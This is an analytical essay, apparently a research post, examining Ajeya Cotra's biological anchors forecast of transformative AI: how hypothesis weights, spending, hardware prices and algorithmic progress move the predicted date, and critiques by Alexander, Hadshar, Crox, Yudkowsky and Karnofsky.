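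With Cotra's other inputs, no choice of weights on the six hypotheses makes TAI by 2030 more likely than not. Even putting all the weight on the lifetime hypothesis gives only a 45% chance that 10²⁸ FLOP would be enough for TAI.

Several hypotheses also contribute to the late end of the distribution. Evolution supplies about 39% of the chance that 10⁴⁰ FLOP is not enough, the long horizon 33% and the medium horizon 23%. The medium horizon contributes this much despite its far lower median because its curve is wide and it has a third of the weight.

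The remainder is the most one-sided weight in the model, since it can only raise the requirement. Including it at 10% raises the median exponent from 34.5 to 35.2, and at 25%, which Cotra considered defensible, the median would be 36.8. A remainder also caps the forecast probability. If it stayed at 25% all century, the probability of TAI by 2100 could not exceed 75%, however cheap computing became.

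Some forecasters have used the weights to account for factors other than the compute requirement. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn adjusts them to allow for delays to TAI from wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unknown problems, which the model does not include. Hobbhahn still finds 2025 to 2040 the most likely period, and tells readers to look at the final distribution of dates and mostly ignore the weights.

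Shifting weight to hypotheses that require more compute, to account for delays such as a pandemic, is a reasonable way to draw a curve that matches one's overall beliefs, but it makes the weights hard to compare with anyone else's. A pandemic that stops work for five years doesn't make long-horizon training any more likely to be necessary. The shift also delays TAI by different amounts depending on how fast affordable compute is growing, so the same shift would represent a longer or shorter delay if the hardware forecast changed. Adding a separate allowance for delays after the compute calculation would avoid both problems.

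### Whether the high and low anchors cancel

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argued in 2026 that the long dispute over which anchors were plausible did not matter very much. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the average close to the medium-horizon anchor, which he considers the most plausible. Removing all the other anchors barely changes the model's estimates.

For the median, the approximation agrees. Keeping only the medium horizon changes the median exponent from 34.5 to 34.6. The reason is easiest to see in the mean. Measured from the medium horizon's 34.5, the three cheaper hypotheses lower the mean by 1.25 OOMs:

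0.056 × 6.5 + 0.222 × 3.5 + 0.111 × 1 ≈ 1.25

The two more expensive ones raise it by 1.31:

0.167 × 3.5 + 0.111 × 6.5 ≈ 1.31

Alexander was unsure whether this balance was the model working as intended or good luck. It depends little on a lucky choice of weights. With equal weights, the lower-compute hypotheses lower the mean by 1.8 orders of magnitude and the higher-compute ones raise it by 1.7, so most of the balance comes from where the anchors happen to lie.

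The remainder has no counterpart at the low-compute end. Using the medium horizon alone, without the remainder or the other five hypotheses, gives a median of 34.6, compared with 35.2 for Cotra's full mixture. Keeping the remainder and giving the medium horizon the other 90% matches the full mixture's median.

The tails change more than the median. Keeping only the medium horizon lowers the chance that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough from 9% to 6%, and the chance that 10⁴⁰ FLOP is not enough from 16% to 11%. These figures depend on the wide curve inferred from Cotra's cut. With the narrower neural-network curves, the chance that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough would fall from about 6% to 1%. Somebody deciding whether to prepare for TAI within ten years would then get a very different answer by using the single anchor, even though the median would hardly change.

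Alexander complains that the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those most people in the debate now expect. High anchors contribute almost nothing to the early part of the distribution, so low and high anchors cannot cancel out there. Any weight on the lifetime or short-horizon hypothesis raises the early probability, regardless of the high anchors.

Alexander's other reason for not worrying about the anchors is less convincing. He argues that because the forecast covers a gap of about twelve OOMs, the differences between horizon lengths matter little compared with an error in algorithmic progress. But the medians for short and long horizons are seven OOMs apart, more than half of that gap. The difference looks small only because the mixture gives weight to both. A forecaster who became sure of either would move the median by three or four OOMs.

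Cancellation therefore protects the median against moderate mistakes in the weights, but gives no assurance that the middle of the list is the right place to be. Alexander mentions a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of AI forecasters, that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. If an effective horizon of that length proved necessary for TAI, the requirement would be about two OOMs above the medium-horizon median, and the balance between the other anchors would do nothing to correct the error. (The team's figure may not describe effective horizon length.)

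### Cotra's aggressive and conservative versions

Cotra published two alternative forecasts alongside her best guess, one with the most aggressive assumptions she found plausible and one with the most conservative. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique of Karnofsky's use of her report, collects the results:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
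| TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Some summaries of the draft give 2080 as the conservative median. Either way, the range is lopsided, with the aggressive median ten years before the best guess and the conservative median 30 or 40 years after it. This is partly because later orders of magnitude of compute take longer to reach in the draft's model.

The probability for 2036 varies by a factor of more than 20, while the probability for 2100 varies by a factor of 1.5. This is partly because the 2036 forecast depends on the thin lower tail of the distribution of compute requirements. By 2100 the compute budget exceeds most of that distribution, so the forecast depends mainly on the chance that the requirement is higher still.

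Cotra presented 2040 and 2090 as the limits of what she could defend, so the range between them is not a confidence interval. A commenter on *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* objected to averaging the two dates as though the best guess had to lie midway between them.

The range also can't be used to test the weights, because the versions differ in other inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the conservative version assumes the most expensive training run of 2025 will use $300 million of compute, while the best guess assumes $1 billion. That difference alone makes the conservative version's starting budget half an order of magnitude smaller.

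The approximate curves give a rough idea of how far the weights alone could move the forecast. Cotra's 18% for 2036 corresponds to a requirement of about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP or less. To raise the probability at that level to 45% by reweighting alone, a forecaster would have to give the lifetime hypothesis about half the total weight and keep the other weights in proportion. To lower it to 2%, the forecaster would have to give nearly all the weight to the long horizon, the evolution hypothesis and the remainder. Given the weights Cotra chose, it is hard to believe she found either extreme plausible, so spending, hardware and algorithms probably account for much of the range.

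The weights also affect how much the forecast depends on spending growth and hardware prices. Hadshar put forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, into Cotra's model without changing the compute requirements. The contestants expected spending to grow and hardware prices to fall much more slowly than Cotra did. Hadshar notes that the model is very sensitive to the distribution of compute requirements, and that even these pessimistic inputs would be consistent with very short timelines if the requirement were low enough. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP is not far beyond what developers could already buy, so slower growth would delay it by a limited time. If the requirement were 10³⁸ FLOP, the delay would accumulate over ten more orders of magnitude. Moving weight towards hypotheses with high compute requirements therefore makes the forecast date depend more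 on trends that have to continue for decades.

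## How inputs shared by all hypotheses move the date

To convert the orders of magnitude (OOMs) between Cotra's hypotheses into years, we need a growth rate for effective compute. That rate depends on spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. An error in any of these affects the dates under every hypothesis, so it does not average out across the mixture.

### From orders of magnitude to years

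If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it gains log₁₀(g) OOMs a year, and each OOM takes

1 / log₁₀(g) years

A budget that doubles every T years contributes a factor of 2^(1/T) to g, and so does a price or a requirement that halves every T years. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double about every two years between 2025 and 2040, and the price of compute to halve every two and a half. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three years under most hypotheses. Taking 2.5 years for algorithms,

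g = 2^(1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5) = 2^1.3 ≈ 2.5

At that rate, an OOM takes two and a half years, and the 13 OOMs between the lifetime and evolution medians take about 33 years. Astral Codex Ten puts actual recent growth at 10.7-fold a year, which would cover the same distance in about 13 years.

The table below compares the effect of growth with the effect of the weights. Effective compute starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows at a constant rate until it reaches the mixture's median requirement, which is 10³⁵·² FLOP with the remainder included. The lower rows shift that median by the amounts calculated earlier for moving 20 percentage points of weight.

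| Weights | 2.5-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2051 | 2032 |
| 20 points from medium horizon to lifetime | 2047 | 2030 |
| 20 points from medium horizon to evolution | 2054 | 2033 |

Reweighting the hypotheses moves the date by three or four years at the slower growth rate and by one or two at the faster rate, while changing the growth rate moves it by about 19 years. With 2.5-fold growth, reweighting alone would give 2032 only if it lowered the median requirement to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is below even the lifetime median.

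Growth also has a large effect on the early part of the forecast. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute reaches about 2 × 10³³ FLOP in 2030. Under Cotra's weights, the chance that this is enough is more than a third, compared with the 8% she gave for that year.

These simplified calculations use a constant growth rate. Cotra's budget grows faster than 2.5-fold before 2025 and much more slowly after 2040, so the match with her median of about 2050 is partly luck.

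### Limits on growth

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, which meant spending had to double about every six months until then. For later years, she based her estimate on how much a company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and she thought a large technology company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project. She guessed that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions on the whole project, with about $100 billion going to compute for the final run.

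She then capped spending on one run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo Project about 3.6% over its four peak years. Once spending hits the cap, it grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. She also capped hardware price-performance at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, seven OOMs better than in 2020.

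Cotra set algorithmic progress separately for each hypothesis. The last column shows when each would reach its limit if algorithms improved at a steady pace from 2020.

| Hypothesis | Requirement halves every | Limit on improvement | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2040 |
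| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2053 |

Hadshar quotes her reasoning that if very little compute is already enough, further reductions should be hard to find. The different limits narrow the gap between the lifetime and evolution medians from 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 to 10 by 2100.

Together these limits slow the forecast growth. Between 2050 and 2100, cheaper hardware adds about 3.4 OOMs and spending adds 0.6, while algorithms add almost nothing. That is about 12 years per OOM, compared with two and a half before 2040. A shift in the weights that raises the requirement by one OOM could therefore delay the date by two or three years or by more than a decade, depending on when it takes effect.

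### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

Hadshar put the 2022 tournament forecasts into Cotra's model but kept its hypotheses and weights the same, which makes this an unusually clean test of the shared inputs. The table compares Cotra's inputs with the median answers of the tournament's superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 80 who took part, 31 or 32 answered each relevant question.

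| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Some of the superforecasters' questions did not quite match Cotra's inputs. Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar, revised in 2022, allows for a better chip and for the discounts that large companies get, whereas the superforecasters were predicting retail prices. For spending, Hadshar uses a doubling time of 2.5 years from 2025 onwards, with Cotra's agreement, although the report's own argument gives about two years up to 2040. The superforecasters' figure for algorithms comes from a question about image recognition up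 to 2030.

The changes to the forecast were large. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090.

| Inputs | TAI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3% | 20% | 60% | 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

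The median inputs also gave 35% by 2070. Hadshar found that spending growth made the biggest difference, followed by hardware prices.

The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress probably helped so little because Hadshar left Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress in place. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, the compute requirement can fall by at most three OOMs. If it halves every 1.6 years from 2025, it reaches that limit by about 2041. After that, only physical compute grows, at 29% a year with the superforecasters' inputs, or one OOM every nine years. Their starting budget is also about 150 times smaller than Cotra's. With these inputs, effective compute reaches 10³⁵·² FLOP in about 2087, close to the median from the full model.

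By 2023, some of the inputs were already wrong. Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was higher than both forecasts and outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. At least one training run had also already cost more than $35 million. Cotra's $1 billion still looked high, at more than ten times the estimated cost of the most expensive run so far, and she had become less confident in it during 2022.

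These misses are surprising because the superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra and were predicting an earlier date. They missed partly because of poor data. On one team, five of the eight members who forecast hardware prices relied on faulty data, and many used an outdated Wikipedia article. Many superforecasters also forecast spending by multiplying the current cost by a modest factor, and some argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years.

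The spending forecast has proved the least accurate input, and it was also the one that most delayed the forecast date. The superforecasters' median starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so developers passed the 2050 figure about 25 years early.

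The test still shows how much the date can change with the weights held fixed, but not what the superforecasters believed about TAI. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, about a tenth of what the model produced from their own inputs. Most of their scepticism must have been about the model itself or its estimate of how much compute would be enough for TAI.

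### Crox's check against data to 2025

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. It still compared a compute requirement with growing effective compute, but added AI systems that speed up AI research. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model, but the data suggested about 12-fold, because each year training runs were using four to five times as much physical compute and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient.

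Astral Codex Ten bases its diagnosis of Cotra's error on this comparison. It gives 3.6-fold as both the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and the actual growth of physical compute, so one of the two is probably a mistake. Crox's figure of 2.5 agrees with what Cotra's own inputs imply.

With his corrections, Crox expected AI to be capable of automating the whole economy by about 2030 instead of 2040. He changed the growth assumptions and also lowered the compute requirement, although Astral Codex Ten presents the new date as the result of putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them. Working up from 2.5%, Crox cut the requirement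 from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

(The 2030 figure is an average that allows for more optimistic and more pessimistic scenarios.)

Growth accounts for three to five of the eleven years and the lower requirement for six to eight, depending on which change comes first. The requirement therefore mattered more, at least in Davidson's model, which counts against the claim that shared inputs caused most of the error. However, Crox regarded the change to the requirement as more debatable than the change to growth, because it depends on a rough judgement about what AI could automate in 2024.

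The weights are also unlikely to explain this. Crox based his new requirement on the performance of existing systems, which was not available to Cotra in 2020, rather than on a choice between biological hypotheses. That requirement lies between her short-horizon and medium-horizon medians, where her mixture had put plenty of probability.

The next table breaks down the growth figures further, comparing the rates Cotra expected after 2025 with recent rates in Crox's data, in OOMs per year.

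| Input | Cotra, after 2025 | Recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Hardware price | 0.12 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Algorithms | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Total | 0.39 | 1.01 to 1.08 |

Algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall, and spending accounts for most of the rest. Astral Codex Ten considers Cotra's spending forecast an impressive success, which is fair up to 2025, when a $1 billion run would have cost only about 2.5 times as much as GPT-4.5. But she expected the rapid growth to end then. If it continues, her later spending figures will be much too low as well.

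Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. If it started at $400 million in 2025, it would reach 1% of US GDP in the early 2030s. Crox expected electricity to become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹ physical FLOP, and money, chips and data at around 10³⁰. His main scenario therefore has growth slowing from 2025.

The slowdown in growth limits how much fast early growth can reduce the importance of the weights. Requirements that developers can meet before the slowdown are met within a few years of one another, but each order of magnitude after it again takes longer. Weight on the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses would then have little effect on the median but would still determine much of the chance of a long delay.

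### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

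She had two other sources. One found that software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed about every 13 months over 21 years. The other was a summary Christiano gave her of a 2013 study of six areas of computing, in which the halving times seemed to range from 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving times to between two and three and a half years. She argued that large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but not on a transformative model, because none existed yet. Progress toward one would have to come from improvements made for other purposes. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

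Those readers would have been closer, since a threefold gain every year halves the requirement every seven or eight months. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to task difficulty, with which measured progress varies by an order of magnitude. Matching a 2012 result was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the savings. The hardest tasks that AI could do had much more room for improvement.

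Cotra's adjustment to the AlexNet trend caused only about 30% of her error. The measured trend was 0.23 OOMs a year, while she forecast about 0.12 and Epoch AI later estimated 0.48. The rest of the error came from her choice of data, and none of her three sources included a rate as fast as Epoch AI's.

Threefold annual gains over the five years to 2025 improve efficiency by a factor of 243, compared with a factor of four at a halving time of 2.5 years. The gap of 1.8 orders of magnitude equals about four and a half years of growth at Cotra's rate. Most of the move from 2050 to the early 2030s therefore depends on the faster trend continuing after 2025, which is still a forecast.

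Astral Codex Ten also argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is true in the constant-growth calculation, where the correction moves the date from 2051 to 2036. In her actual model, a faster rate would change little without higher limits on total progress. At threefold gains a year, algorithmic progress would reach the medium-horizon hypothesis's limit of three OOMs by 2026. At Cotra's original rate it reaches that limit by 2040, still about ten years before her median date. If the requirement is out of reach until after 2040, both rates give the same date. A forecaster who accepts the new rate has to raise the limits too, and in retrospect the original limits look like an equally serious mistake.

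The threefold figure is uncertain because it comes from a fairly small number of models evaluated on different tests, and it doesn't fully separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Some improvements work for only one family of models, which would make the true rate of lasting progress lower. But the transformer, the design behind modern language models, beats older designs only at large scale, so comparisons between small models can miss part of the gain.

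Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have raised the rate again. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. The index combines results on many benchmarks and does not measure effective compute, so the increase cannot be converted directly into OOMs. A forecast that counts only training compute could still omit some causes of the faster rise.

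### Whether the forecast rests on one or two inputs

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued early on that the weights and anchors mattered little. In his view, Cotra's model depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper and denser computer chips, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, even the computation needed to rerun evolution eventually becomes affordable.

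His evidence was the model's probability of TAI by 2100, which was 78% with Cotra's full hardware forecast, 52% with about three orders of magnitude of hardware improvement, and 34% with none.

These numbers support a weaker conclusion than his. The full hardware forecast adds about seven OOMs and 44 percentage points, or about six points per OOM, as expected from a mixture with seven or eight percentage points of probability per OOM near its median and less further out. A third of the probability remains even without any progress in hardware. An assumption about chips in 2080 has almost no effect on the chance of TAI by 2036, the question that mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

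Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he never quite understood nostalgebraist's objection about Moore's law, since every long-range forecast takes some background conditions for granted. He adds that developers now seem likely to build human-level AI before Moore's law runs out. But nostalgebraist had also said, almost in passing, that readers should distrust the forecast of algorithmic progress because it rested on one paper about image classifiers. He complained that Cotra had spent her time "on the wrong things". Alexander considers him right in spirit, because a complicated model can depend on a few numbers that its author hardly examined.

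Karnofsky offered a more general defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for putting limits on the plausible dates. This addresses the objection that nobody knows which anchor is right. It is less helpful against an error in the assumed growth rate, because if effective compute grows much faster than the model assumes, the early limit is wrong along with the median.

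### Single values and overconfidence

Hobbhahn complained that using single values for the growth inputs made the forecast overconfident. Even someone who knew exactly how much compute TAI needs would have been unsure of the date by decades. With the requirement fixed at 10³⁵·² FLOP, for example, twofold growth a year from 2020 gives a date of about 2061, 2.5-fold growth gives 2051 and fivefold growth gives 2037.

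Hobbhahn also thought the 2020 report gave too little weight to short timelines. He says he collected his disagreements before seeing where they led, and would have argued for longer timelines if they had implied them. His revised model assumed faster algorithmic progress than Cotra's. This assumption proved right, though he had two more years of data. In a note added to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* in December 2023, he moved his median to 2030 or earlier, which was earlier than his aggressive forecast of the year before.

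Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions partly addressed the problem, and readers could change any input in her spreadsheet. According to Astral Codex Ten, full distributions would have made a formal sensitivity analysis possible, which might have identified algorithmic progress as an input that needed more work.

That seems right, but a distribution helps only if it is wide enough. If Cotra had built one from the halving times in her sources, it would have run from 13 to 36 months, and she would probably have shifted it upwards. A halving time of seven or eight months would still have been in its far tail or outside it. The superforecasters did give ranges for their inputs, but within a year the price of compute was outside their 90% interval.

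## Whether the right hypothesis is on the list

Even with the right growth rates, the forecast would depend on whether any of the six hypotheses describes how developers will build TAI. A mixture divides probability among the hypotheses its author lists, plus any share reserved for unlisted ones, which Cotra set at 10%. Her most prominent critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought no list of this kind could work.

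### The remainder

Cotra reserves 10% for compute requirements above even the evolution hypothesis, which leaves 90% for the listed hypotheses. Yet in her 2022 update, she wrote that her model had given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work. Her footnote cites the cumulative probabilities in her spreadsheet, where 80% is the total up to and including the long-horizon hypothesis. This is the chance of success with a large but not astronomically large amount of compute. The rest of the 90% belongs to the evolution hypothesis, whose 10⁴¹ FLOP presumably counted as astronomical.

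The remainder falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100, which seems to conflict with Cotra's assumption that TAI will not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds everything on the list. The likely explanation is that, besides steady algorithmic progress, she considered breakthroughs that would make an impossible training problem feasible. Astral Codex Ten quotes this passage from her report.

The fall in the remainder has little effect on the median. If the fall is steady, the remainder is still about 7.7% in 2050, and the forecast for that year is only one percentage point higher than with a constant 10%. By 2100 the difference is about six points, though the weight on the lifetime hypothesis, for example, rises only from 5% to 5.4%. In this model, a breakthrough can provide a route where there was none, but not one that needs less compute than the routes already listed.

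The model has nothing comparable at the low-compute end, although two of its features partly make up for this. First, Cotra read each hypothesis broadly. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), she assumed that many "unknown unknown" paths lay within the same range of difficulty as the one she had described. The short-horizon weight therefore covers an unforeseen method that needs 10³¹ FLOP. Second, the model lowers the requirement as algorithms improve, but only by two to five OOMs, so it could not represent a method invented in 2035 that cut the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

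A forecaster could add a separate allowance. Let P be the model's probability of TAI by some year, and let u be the probability that an unlisted, cheaper method has produced TAI by then. If the two are independent, the new probability is

P + u × (1 − P)

The table uses invented rates for u, starting from zero in 2025, and interpolates between Cotra's published figures to find the medians.

| Version | TAI by 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
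|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 18% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Without the remainder | 20% | 51% | 80% | 2050 |
| With u rising by half a point a year | 23% | 54% | 86% | 2048 |
| With u rising by one point a year | 27% | 60% | 95% | 2045 |

Removing the remainder, the weight reserved for compute requirements above those of the listed hypotheses, makes the median two years earlier. Adding even a modest weight for a method that needs less compute than any of them makes it four years earlier, so leaving out that possibility could easily matter more than including the remainder.

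Cotra knew that the model covered only some of the routes to TAI and that this should make its probabilities too low. In the passages that Karnofsky quotes, she weighed this against other distortions, many of which made the probabilities too high, and treated the output as a rough central estimate. Some of her technical advisers still thought the estimate was somewhat low. She acknowledged that a more principled analysis would handle these considerations separately. Because she let them offset one another, readers also can't see how much probability she gave to a new method, which Yudkowsky and Karnofsky later argued about.

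### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level general ability, rather than TAI. Roodman had wanted to combine Cotra's frameworks differently, but Yudkowsky wanted to discard them. Changing the weights cannot improve the forecast if none of the frameworks contains information about the date.

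Yudkowsky starts from the premise that the date depends on three quantities: how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware AI requires at each level of knowledge. Hardware follows a fairly smooth trend, but nobody can graph the other two, and the forecast needs both. He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict the date without knowing the current minimum.

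Yudkowsky then argues that biology cannot supply the missing information. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people understand less about how they use it. Counting evolution's computation instead of one brain's does not fix this, because human researchers do not search for designs the way natural selection does.

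The remaining premise is that methods will change before the forecast date. Knowledge is rarely lost, and developers have strong reasons to look for methods that need less compute. Yudkowsky recalls somebody estimating in about 2006 that evolution had used 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. By 2020 researchers could train large networks by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step and is the method assumed in Cotra's neural-network hypotheses. He estimates that this reduced the compute required by ten OOMs. A forecast centred on 2050 leaves three decades for a similar change.

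He concludes from these premises that mixing several such estimates, however wide their distributions, still produces "a load of nonsense". He also thinks a long report full of alternative calculations would do harm by making readers trust the result more.

The comparison with 20 watts works best against the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, which are based on adjusted biological totals. The three neural-network hypotheses, which have 65% of the weight, use data requirements estimated from experiments on actual networks. Their model size is still based on the brain, which Yudkowsky also rejects because the first AGI might not be a single large network. But Cotra's comparison of models with bees and mice was some evidence for a link between size and ability. This evidence is weak support for a forecast, but it is stronger than any evidence for a link between AI and 20 watts.

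Cotra's model accounts for improving methods by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that if this were right, the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with only 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. He found this absurd, because networks with many layers barely worked in 2006. The winning entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, that era's best-known machine-learning contest, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models, partly because nobody knew how to improve results much by using a single larger model.

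Some advances cannot be treated as multipliers on compute, because when an old method cannot reach a result with any amount of compute, no finite multiplier describes the improvement. Cotra's remainder allows for such advances, but it shrinks by only seven percentage points in 75 years.

### Whether the estimates are uninformative or too high

The argument so far implies that Cotra's figures give no information about the date. Yudkowsky also believed they were predictably too high. He argued that a well-designed mind could use less computation than a brain, since chips can perform a billion steps in sequence in the time neurons perform about a hundred. He also estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows.

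The two beliefs are in tension, as Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy points out. If training a brain-sized network would work, the compute it needs is a soft upper limit on the requirement, so the estimate is informative. If it might not work with any amount of compute, the true requirement could be higher, and nobody can say that the estimate is predictably too high. Yudkowsky accepted that the objection had some merit and separated his claims. He learned very little about the date from the method, and he concluded that Cotra's dates were too late from a different model of his own. His expectation of earlier AGI therefore does not follow from his criticism of the anchors.

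For readers who insisted on biology, Yudkowsky suggested treating evolution and a single brain as two ends of a scale. As knowledge improves, the compute required by the most efficient available method moves away from the amount evolution used and towards the amount one brain uses. In Cotra's mixture, this would mean steadily shifting weight towards the hypotheses that require less compute, whereas she kept their relative weights fixed. Yudkowsky did not think this would give good dates either, but he considered it better than an estimate without the shift.

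He also rejected the idea that doubting one's own model should push the forecast later. Someone who spreads the probability so widely that the median is 50,000 years away is making a confident claim, because they are also about 99% sure that AGI will not arrive within 1,000 years. The same point applies to Cotra's remainder, which covers only the ways of being wrong that delay TAI.

### Bounds without weights

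Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism did not apply, because the report did not assume that developers would use the methods of 2020. He argued that by the time one known route is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or a cheaper one, so the model gives a soft upper limit on when TAI will arrive. In Cold Takes he went further, saying that TAI almost certainly would not come from the huge trial-and-error training runs in the model. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader.

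The disagreement then is about whether the known route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. He also doubted that a new paradigm was likely to take over by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs. Neither had a decisive argument, and Karnofsky described his view as "tentative and probably true".

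He drew three conclusions from the model:

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These figures do not come from the hypothesis weights. For the 2060 figure, Karnofsky asked himself how surprised he would be if TAI had not arrived by then, despite 40 more years of research and enough compute for some enormous training runs. He would be mildly surprised, which on most topics he would translate into a 60% to 65% probability. He lowered this to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof.

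Bounds like these need weights in some years but not in others. A mixture's probability is an average of its components' probabilities, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. By 2100, Cotra's limits allow hardware that delivers 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar and spending of about $2 trillion on one training run, for a total of 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Algorithmic progress lowers the evolution median from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP by the same year. Putting all the weight on evolution therefore gives a probability slightly above half, and a 3% remainder barely changes it. Any other weights give a higher probability.

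The probability of TAI by 2036 depends almost entirely on the weights. With the approximate curves used earlier for the mixture, it is about 2% if all the weight is on the evolution hypothesis and about 75% if it is all on the lifetime hypothesis. Karnofsky's claim of at least 10% requires some weight on the hypotheses that require less compute, or some other reason to expect early TAI. His bounding argument therefore supports the claim about 2100 much better than the one about 2036.

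The late bound still depends on the remainder, the weight left for none of the six hypotheses being right, because the bound fails if no amount of scaling works. If the six hypotheses keep Cotra's proportions, the remainder would have to be nearly 60% to lower the probability of transformative AI by 2100 to 33%, Karnofsky's lower limit. Cotra could not see how anyone would defend a remainder of 50%. The bound also depends on the growth forecasts. With Cotra's weights unchanged, the most conservative superforecaster inputs gave a probability of only 31% by 2100.

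The model gives no comparable limit on how early TAI could come, since a method that needs less compute could always appear. Karnofsky capped the probability of TAI by 2036 at 50%, mainly because so many things would have to go right by then. That cap now looks too low, since by early 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that a date of 2030 matched the general mood.

### What happened to the predicted change of method

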